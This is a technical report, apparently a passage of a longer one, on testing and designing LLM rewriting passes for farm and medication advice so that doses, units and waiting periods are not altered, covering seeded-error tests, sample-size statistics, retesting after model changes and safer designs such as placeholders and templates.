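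The difference between the two sets is unlikely to be due to chance. If the errors were independent, the 95 percent range for the miss rate would be about 1 to 8 percent on the first set and 12 to 20 percent on the larger one. The true ranges are wider, because several errors came from the same answer or passage. The paper doesn't report a false alarm rate for the larger set, so it's unclear how often the verifier would reject correct versions of those passages.

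A verifier that examines only the doses in a text also can't detect a missing dose. Omissions were the most common problem in the Bath guidelines, so a seeded set for a rewriting pass should include them and the other kinds of change listed earlier, with a separate result for each kind.

The right clean controls depend on the check being tested. KrishokTech used unaltered answers, which suited its verifier. Unaltered answers would be too easy for a check that compares a rewrite with its source answer, because two identical texts have no differences to misjudge. Harmless rewordings, such as "2 weeks" for "14 days", would test such a check better.

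The clinical-trial competition run by Jullien and colleagues is a useful model. They had ChatGPT rewrite statements in ways that kept the meaning and in ways that changed it, and people corrected or discarded the poor results. The final test contained 1,500 ordinary paraphrases but only 224 numerical rewordings that kept the meaning, partly because many statements had no numbers. An operator should therefore start with answers that contain many doses.

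The competition also showed why both kinds of text are necessary. One entry, based on GPT-4, correctly changed its verdict on 95 percent of the altered statements but kept its verdict on only 78 percent of the harmless ones, so it was much better at detecting differences than at identifying which ones mattered.

### Do seeded errors resemble real ones?

A check can do much better on seeded errors than on real ones. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. They imitated the common types of error by replacing words and numbers in other articles, then asked GPT-5.4 to find the mistakes. It scored 52.0 on the imitations and 16.9 on 147 real errors, on a scale that combines misses and false alarms and where 100 is perfect. A check on a rewriting pass should score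 higher because it can compare the output with the source text, which GPT-5.4 did not have. Even so, its score on seeded errors may overstate how well it catches real ones.

Thirty of the imitations contained no error, and 75 could be detected from bad grammar or the replacement alone. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 found wrong units relatively easily because they often produced absurd results, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams. Thousandfold overdoses will be similarly easy to find, so an operator who seeds them should also include plausible errors, such as a per-acre rate changed to a per-hectare one.

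Older research on related tasks supports the same conclusion. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) found that artificial errors occurred in different proportions from those of real summarising models, and that checkers trained on the artificial errors did poorly on the real ones. *HalOmi* (2023) compared normal machine translations with those from a deliberately disturbed model, and concluded that results from the disturbed model probably don't apply to normal translations. This is a reason to be cautious about using a weak rewriting model to produce more errors.

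An LLM that writes the test texts can add unplanned mistakes. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), researchers planted small changes of certainty in LLM rewrites, such as replacing "often" with "always". A review of 24 source texts and their rewrites found the planted change clear in 22, but 20 also contained another change. If a check rejects a text with both kinds of change, the operator can't tell whether the check found the planted one. It is safer to put one error into a text that a person has already verified, and to have a person read the result.

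The best test material is real errors from the service's own rewriting pass, but these may be scarce. At a change rate of 0.1 percent, finding 100 errors would take about 100,000 rewrites. Most operators will have to start with seeded errors and gradually replace them with real ones.

### How many rewrites are enough?

Suppose a test finds no altered instructions. If the true change rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent rewrites all keep their instructions intact is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

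(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For a service that sends 1.5 million messages a year, the limits would be:

| Rewrites with no changes found | Upper limit on the change rate | Altered messages a year at that limit |
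|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 150 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But an operator who tested 300 rewritten answers and found nothing wrong has not ruled out 15,000 altered messages a year. A small test is also likely to miss a moderate problem. If one rewrite in 1,000 changes an instruction, a test of 300 rewrites has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one such change, while a test of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance.

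An operator who wants more certainty can use the general formula, 1 − *α*^(1/*n*), where *α* is the accepted chance of being wrong. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends such a formula for its flexibility. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 in 3/*n* becomes about 4.6, so a limit of 1 percent requires about 460 clean rewrites instead of 300.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. Claims about individual subgroups therefore require larger tests. If the operator divides 3,000 rewrites evenly among ten languages, finding no errors gives an upper bound of only 1 percent on the error rate in each language.

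When the test does find changes, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7 for one change, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One altered instruction in 3,000 rewrites gives an upper limit of 0.16 percent. Anyone who then corrects the prompt to fix that rewrite needs to test it on new instructions, because it would be wrong to rerun the same set and report zero changes.

These limits assume that the reviewers notice every change. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers notice only half of the altered instructions, finding none in 3,000 rewrites supports a limit of 0.2 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

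Reading only the pairs of texts that a program or LLM judge has flagged takes less work than reading all 3,000, but it can't show how many errors the program or judge missed. In the audit of medical web texts, for example, the researchers read every pair that a model had flagged for invented facts and found only that most of the flags were right.

Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged rewrites fills part of that gap. Suppose the check flags 60 of 3,000 rewrites and reviewers confirm 12 real changes. They also read a random 300 of the 2,940 unflagged rewrites and find no changes. Up to 1 percent of the unflagged rewrites, or about 29, could still contain one. The overall change rate could therefore be from 0.4 to about 1.4 percent, with most of the uncertainty coming from the unread rewrites.

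### What still gets through

The share of messages that reach readers with an altered instruction is the change rate multiplied by the miss rate. If the pass alters 1 percent of instructions and the check misses 15 percent of the alterations, that share is 0.15 percent. For the service with 1.5 million messages a year, that is 2,250 messages a year.

The 15 percent is close to the miss rate of KrishokTech's verifier on the larger set, but that average may not fit the mix of errors that a rewriting pass makes. Suppose that 1,000 messages include ten altered instructions, of which two have wrong amounts, four have wrong units and four have invented waiting periods. At its miss rate for each type, the verifier would miss none of the wrong amounts, about 1.1 of the wrong units and about 1.4 of the invented waiting periods. About 2.5 altered messages would go undetected, instead of the 1.5 expected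 at 15 percent.

By the rule of three, even catching all 76 overdoses is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 4 percent for that type of error.

The same rule applies to false alarms. With no rejections among 38 controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be near 8 percent. If 1,000 messages included ten altered instructions, a check that caught 85 percent of them and had an 8 percent false-alarm rate would flag 8 or 9 real changes and 79 harmless rewordings, so only about one flag in ten would be real. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, nearly half would be real. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 harmless rewordings with no rejections.

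Using several checks together raises the false-alarm rate. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors of AI-written text, each set to wrongly flag 1 percent of human-written abstracts. Together, the detectors wrongly flagged 11.9 percent. An operator who combines a numeric-consistency check with an LLM judge should therefore measure the false-alarm rate of the combination.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the model, prompt and languages tested. Models that rewrote patients' stories differed widely in how often they invented values, and a specialist model isn't necessarily safer. When Singh and colleagues had OpenBioLLM, a medical model, rewrite cases before answering exam questions, its accuracy fell by 37.9 percentage points, while 11 other models gained 2.2 points on average. Its medical training seems to have weakened its ability to follow the rewriting instructions.

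The model can change even if the operator does nothing. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, warned that providers often update models silently and argued that developers need to retest their prompts. Providers also announce replacements, sometimes after only a few months. According to Google (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on August 13, and on October 8 the company announced that requests for it would go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that requests for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to 3.8 Flash since December 1. A farm-advice service's rewriting model could have changed that day while its code still named 2.5 Pro.

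Settings can also disappear. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, so developers should stop relying on it. An operator who had tested only at temperature zero would need to test again without the setting.

The check should also be tested again when the rewriting model changes, because a new model may make different kinds of errors. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors, trained on a company's earlier models, caught more than 99 percent of rewrites just before one change of model generation and 3.8 percent just after it. Those detectors depended on writing style. A program that compares 2 ml with 5 ml should be much less sensitive to a new style, but a trained checker or an LLM judge might not be.

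Results differed widely between prompts in the grammar experiments, so changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. A new language requires its own seeded errors. Among the Nikkei corrections, 23 came from choosing the wrong Japanese character for a word that sounds the same, a mistake that an English test set would not include.

After a small edit to the prompt, the operator can first run a short test set containing all past failures and the hardest answers. If the new prompt fails on any of them, the full test is unnecessary. If it passes them all, the operator should run the full test before the new prompt goes live.

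Even the full test can miss a small rise in the change rate. An operator would need about 23,500 separate answers for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Retesting is good at catching a model that has become much worse, but few services could collect enough answers to detect a small difference.

### Sampling live answers

Live traffic can supply some of the missing numbers. For each message, the service should store the source answer, the rewrite, the check's result, the prompt version and the model version the provider reports. Reviewers then read the rejected rewrites to count false alarms, and a random sample of those that passed to find errors the check missed.

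Complaints are a poor substitute for testing, because readers can't report changes they don't notice. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they advise in their guidance against using the rate of voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

A sample of 100 passed rewrites a day would probably reveal a serious failure quickly. If a new model left 3 percent of passed rewrites with an altered instruction, the first day's sample would have a 95 percent chance of containing one. At 0.1 percent, it would take about a month to reach the same chance. The operator can take extra samples of rewrites about the most dangerous products, and during the first few weeks after a change of model, as long as it weights the results to match normal traffic when estimating the overall rate.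 Every altered instruction that reviewers find should go into the test set for the check, where it is more useful than another seeded error.

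## Keeping quantities out of the model's hands, and what to deliver when a check fails

A service can also prevent changed doses by giving the model less to write. These designs run roughly from the weakest protection to the strongest:

| Design | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Instruction to keep the numbers | the whole answer |
| Edit list | suggested replacements for particular words |
| Placeholders | everything except the dosage records |
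| Verbatim block | only the greeting and explanation |
| Assembly from fields | nothing; it only labels parts of the source answer |

All of them still need a check, because the words around a dose can change what a reader does with it.

### Telling the model to keep the numbers

The simplest measure is to add an instruction to the prompt. The prompt for Farmer.Chat's stitching layer includes "Preserve all quantitative data" and a rule against adding information. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* gives an example of a reply that broke the second rule. Given three facts about spraying imidacloprid on rice, the model added suggestions about neem oil and natural predators. The rest of the prompt may encourage such additions, since it asks for reasons, practical examples and a length of 150 to 300 words, which is hard to reach from three short facts without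 adding something.

GPT-4 also did not always reach the similarity score of 0.9 specified in the Bath prompts. Jones and colleagues calculated a score of 0.88 for three of the 20 guidelines.

Instructions help somewhat, as they did in the experiments on certainty by Belem and colleagues, but the humanizer still lost or changed a few numbers when instructed to keep them all. The instruction is easy to add and should be in every prompt, but it can't be the only safeguard.

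### Asking for edits instead of a new text

With an edit list, the model proposes replacements and an ordinary program applies them to the source answer, leaving all other words unchanged. The program can also check each edit before applying it and reject any that would corrupt a dose. Suppose the source answer is "For thrips on chilli spray profenofos 50% at 2 ml per litre of water. Not to harvest within 3 days."

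| Original words | Proposed replacement | Program's decision |
|---|---|---|
| "For thrips on chilli spray" | "To control thrips on your chilli, spray" | apply |
| "at 2 ml per litre of water" | "at 2 ml" | refuse, because the denominator is gone |
| "Not to harvest within" | "Please do not harvest within" | send to an LLM judge, because it contains a negation |

The program should also confirm that the original words occur only once. Otherwise it could apply an edit to the wrong product's waiting period.

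*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a strict version of this design for protecting privacy. The model receives a text with some passages marked and may return only replacements for those passages. A dose service could mark the greeting and explanation and freeze the rest. The design is useful to copy, though the privacy tool provides no evidence about doses.

Edit lists suit grammar correction better than tone changes, which often require moving or merging sentences. The service has to reject any output that isn't a list of edits, because Laban and colleagues found that models may write out the whole text anyway.

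### Replacing the dose with a placeholder

Placeholders allow freer rewriting. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes using them for names and phone numbers. A program replaces each private value with a numbered label, sends the labelled text to the LLM, and can put the real values back afterwards.

The same procedure works for doses. For example, this source answer gives the same profenofos dose for two crops but different waiting periods: "On chilli, spray profenofos 50% at 2 ml per litre of water and do not harvest within 3 days. On onion, spray profenofos 50% at 2 ml per litre of water and do not harvest within 80 days." The program stores the rest of the chilli sentence after "On chilli," as DOSE-A and the rest of the onion sentence after "On onion," as DOSE-B. It then sends the model "On chilli, DOSE-A. On onion, DOSE-B."

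| What the model returns | Fault | Would counting placeholders reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| "On your chilli plants, DOSE-A. On your onions, DOSE-B." | none | no fault to find |
| "On your chilli and onions, DOSE-A." | DOSE-B dropped | yes |
| "On your chilli plants, DOSE-A. On your onions, DOSE-A." | DOSE-A duplicated, DOSE-B dropped | yes |
| "On your onions, DOSE-A. On your chilli plants, DOSE-B." | both attached to the wrong crop | no |
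| "On your chilli plants, DOSE-A. On your onions, DOSE-B. Repeat weekly." | interval added | no |

The wrong-crop error is the most dangerous. Each placeholder appears once and every number returns intact, but the farmer could harvest the onions 77 days too early. Storing the crop inside the placeholder, so that DOSE-B begins with "On onion", fixes this. The model can then reorder the two instructions without changing their meaning.

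*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured how well placeholders for personal data survive rewriting. Two fairly small models wrote summaries and reply letters from artificial documents, which is much heavier rewriting than a tone pass. In UK English, Beskorovainyi's own software restored at least 99 percent of the placeholders in 760 answers. In Russian it restored only 94.6 percent of the name placeholders, mainly because it produced wrong forms of surnames, which change with their role in the sentence. Chemical names could cause similar errors in languages such as Tamil that add endings to nouns. Storing a whole clause instead of just the name avoids most of these errors.

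The test did not check whether each value returned to the right place, so it would have missed the swap between chilli and onions.

Many other placeholder faults are easy to detect. An earlier version of Beskorovainyi's software failed to restore placeholders that had lost a bracket, but a program can search for them. In *PromptGraph* (2026), another privacy tool, a program restores a placeholder only if its label matches a stored entry and the entry passes further checks, and leaves altered or invented placeholders unresolved. A dose service could reject any answer with an unresolved or missing placeholder, which would expose errors that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

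Finding all the values is harder. In Beskorovainyi's final test, the best existing tool for UK English left at least one whole private value visible in 58 percent of documents. With about 26 values per document, that means the tool missed roughly 3 percent of values, if the misses were independent. An advice answer has fewer values, but any dose the program missed would reach the model as ordinary text. The program should therefore hold back any text that still contains a digit or unit after the replacement, and the numeric-consistency check should still run at the end.

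With the tapioca answer, a placeholder containing "75 kilograms potashac" would have preserved the last trace of "per acre", but left the farmer with a word few people could understand.

### Printing the instruction unchanged

A service can go further and let the model write only the text around the instruction. For the chilli answer, the model might explain that thrips are tiny insects that feed on young leaves. The program then prints the adviser's instruction word for word after the explanation.

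This makes checking much easier. A greeting rarely needs to contain a dose, so the program can reject any model-written text that includes a digit, a number word, a unit or a chemical name. The program still needs an LLM judge to catch sentences such as "You can pick the chillies soon after spraying", which contradicts the waiting period without using a number.

The program should print the whole instruction instead of choosing parts of it. KrishokTech's text-message programs, which copied only selected details, sometimes left out a dose or a chemical's name. Reza and colleagues conclude that such a message can't replace the full answer, which should remain available. They also note that a text message holds only 70 characters of Bengali script. A 160-character answer already takes two or three messages, and one more may be worth sending to keep the chemical's name.

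A verbatim block works well if the instruction is already clear. If it isn't, the rewrite can make the introduction friendlier, but the instruction stays as hard to follow as before.

### Assembling the instruction from its parts

Amazon Pharmacy faced this problem with doctors' directions, which its technicians retype in plain language before a pharmacist checks them. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, which suggests wording to the technicians. MEDIC changes the text more than a tone pass would, but its model never writes a dose.

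MEDIC first uses hundreds of rules to standardise abbreviations and spelling. A small language model then labels the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route, frequency and reason. Finally, a program puts those parts in a fixed order and fills certain gaps from a drug database. For example, if a doctor omits "by mouth", the program can add it when the database lists that route for the drug.

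The developers trained the labelling model to mark what the doctor wrote, even if it was wrong, and left corrections to the final step. In a test on 10,000 artificial directions, the model mislabelled six of 160,484 parts. The team had built those directions the same way as most of the training examples, so real ones are probably harder.

Five guardrails stop MEDIC from making a suggestion:

- A labelled part conflicts with the drug database, such as "apply" for a tablet.
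- A part has more than one value, such as different morning and evening doses.
- The direction has a dose but lacks a verb that the drug requires.
- The direction has no frequency.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and the direction has no dose.

The guardrails stopped about 20 percent of MEDIC's suggestions. Reviewers examined suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted errors that could have led to a near miss, a mistake the pharmacy catches before it reaches the patient. A T5 model that was trained on 1.5 million past directions and generated text freely made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC. But on the directions that MEDIC did answer, T5 made 0.58 times as many as MEDIC. MEDIC did better overall largely because its guardrails sent the difficult cases to people, while T5 answered them all with misleadingly high confidence scores.

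Pais and colleagues also found that a general-purpose Claude model with ten examples in its prompt made 4.38 times as many errors as MEDIC. Current models are much stronger, so this ratio is out of date.

After Amazon Pharmacy started using MEDIC, near misses involving directions fell by 33 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 26 to 40 percent). The study compared MEDIC with the older automated system it replaced, before and after the switch, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. Technicians and pharmacists also continued to review the directions. The study covers only directions with one dose and one schedule. These make up over 98 percent of Amazon's total, but the rest include some of the riskiest.

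MEDIC required a drug database, labelled examples and a lot of pharmacists' time. Its wording can also be stiff, and T5 was better at fixing slips such as "two tablet". A farm service with a few dozen products could use a simpler version. Agronomists would approve one sentence pattern, such as "Mix [amount] of [product] in each [denominator]", and a program would fill it from the dosage record. The LLM would write only the explanation. This is probably the best of the designs for dangerous products, provided the program holds back any answer whose fields it can't fill.

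### Falling back to the source answer

A service also has to decide what to deliver when a check fails. PharmMT delivers the doctor's original direction, an approach Li and colleagues call "graceful backoff". Delivering the original text is the natural fallback for a rewriting pass, because it removes every error the pass introduced.

The disadvantage is that the reader may not understand the original. PharmMT reduces this problem by applying its wording rules to the direction before delivering it, but the rules don't cover everything. On their own, they turned "1 puff aero pow br act bid" into "Inhale 1 puff aero pow br act twice a day", and "1/2 tab bid orally 90" into a sentence ending "twice a day 90". A patient would have to guess that the 90 means days. PharmMT also applies the rules after its numeric check, so a faulty rule could introduce an error that goes undetected, and running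 the check last would be safer.

The fallback helps only when the check detects a problem. In a review of 300 of PharmMT's final directions, produced with the fallback in place, 17 had fundamental errors and 23 lacked essential information.

Falling back to the source answer also works only if that answer is sound. If a program blocks the mealybug answer because it doesn't recognise "ephate", returning the source answer would deliver the same suspicious profenofos rate in worse English. The operator therefore needs two rules: the service can send the source answer if it was good and the rewrite changed it, but a person should see it first if the source answer itself looks wrong.

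A less drastic option is to restore the original version of only the sentence that failed. The farmer keeps the clearer explanation and gets the adviser's exact words for the dose. The program then has to check the combined text again, because a phrase such as "this product" could now refer to the wrong chemical.

### Deleting the sentence

KrishokTech removes a sentence with an unsupported dose and delivers the rest. This stops the farmer from using the wrong number, but the remaining advice can still be dangerous. Suppose a draft reads: "Spray mancozeb as soon as you see dark spots. Use 20 g per litre of water. Repeat after a week." Without the middle sentence, the farmer is told what to spray, when to spray it and when to repeat, but not how much to use. A careful farmer would read the packet, but others might guess or use the rate for another product.

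KrishokTech's website has a panel that shows the removed claim and the evidence for the remaining advice, which should help farmers who open it. In a blinded review, raters judged 46 of 47 answers from the guarded system safe and actionable, and the remaining one vague but harmless. That is encouraging, but the sample wasn't limited to answers that had a sentence removed.

Deletion makes more sense for KrishokTech than for a rewriting pass, because KrishokTech's model drafts new advice and there may be no correct sentence to restore. A rewriting pass always has the source answer. If a service deletes a dose, it should remove the whole recommendation for that product and tell the farmer where to get the rate. KrishokTech already refers some high-risk requests to a call centre.

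### Trying again or asking a person

Jones and colleagues suggest a retry. This takes little compute, but at temperature zero it may produce the same error, so the new prompt should include the difference that the check found.

Unlimited retries can also let more errors through, so it's better to stop early for answers that often fail the check. Suppose half of all rewrites of garbled answers change the dose, and the check misses 15 percent of those changes but never rejects a good rewrite. With one attempt and a fallback, 7.5 percent of delivered answers will have a changed dose. Allowing one retry before the fallback raises this to about 10.7 percent, if the attempts are independent. Retrying until a version passes raises it to about 13 percent, because each new attempt may produce another wrong dose that the check misses.

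Sending the text to a person is the safest response if that person has the time and knowledge to judge it. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (Reis, Albergaria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brazilian system in which an LLM writes instructions to accompany a prescription. In a trial with 62 health professionals, reviewers found that instructions could lead to incorrect use in 15 to 19 of the 66 assessments of each model. The models were writing new instructions, so a tone pass should do much better. The team plans to let the prescriber accept, edit or delete each text and take responsibility for the final version.

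That arrangement suits a clinic, where the prescriber is present and knows the patient. But a farm service would have to find an agronomist while the pest spreads. It could send the non-chemical advice immediately and tell the farmer that an adviser is checking the dose and will reply by a stated time.

### The harm of leaving the text alone

Dropping the rewriting pass would avoid all these risks but leave unclear instructions as they are, and those cause errors too. Li and colleagues cite a study that found incorrect or confusing language in 10.1 percent of electronic prescriptions. The same study found 832 ways of writing "Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily". Pais and colleagues give the example "500 mg before procedure", which leaves the patient to work out how many tablets to take.

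The best evidence for clearer wording is the randomised experiment mentioned earlier, in which error-free intravenous doses rose 2.5-fold. Jones, McGrogan and colleagues (2020), in *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, asked 273 nurses and midwives to prepare and give an infusion to a training dummy. Half used the existing guideline. The others used a version that contained the same information but had been revised after testing with nurses. The researchers disguised the drug's name so that participants had to rely on the text.

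| Result | Existing guideline | Revised guideline |
|---|---|---|
| No guideline-related errors | 20% | 48% |
| At least one moderate or severe guideline-related error | 59% | 49% |

The first difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The second could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that clearer wording prevents the most serious mistakes. Participants with the revised guideline also finished about a minute and a half sooner. *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines* estimates that this kind of revision saves money in high-risk situations, such as when a nurse gives an unfamiliar drug.

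An LLM may not improve a guideline as much as user testing does. The people who revised the voriconazole guideline had watched nurses struggle with it, and they added tables and equations for difficult calculations. When the Bath team later gave GPT-4 the original guideline, the Flesch-Kincaid grade fell only from 10.5 to 10.3, compared with 7.9 for the user-tested version. For another drug, aminophylline, GPT-4's version scored 9.8, slightly worse than the original's 9.7, while the user-tested version scored 8.3.

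A fair evaluation compares the harm the pass prevents with the harm it adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that readers misunderstand 200 of 10,000 source answers, and that rewriting lowers this to 120 but introduces 15 changed doses that the check misses. The pass then prevents 80 misunderstandings but adds 15 wrong doses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each error is and how many of the confused readers would have asked for help. Someone who reads a clearly written but wrong dose has no reason to ask.

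The comparison should also include the safer designs, since a fixed sentence pattern may prevent most of the 80 misunderstandings without adding the 15 wrong doses. The benefit also depends on the readers, since farmers used to the advisers' keyword notes may already find "profenofos 50%, 2 ml per litre of water" clear enough.
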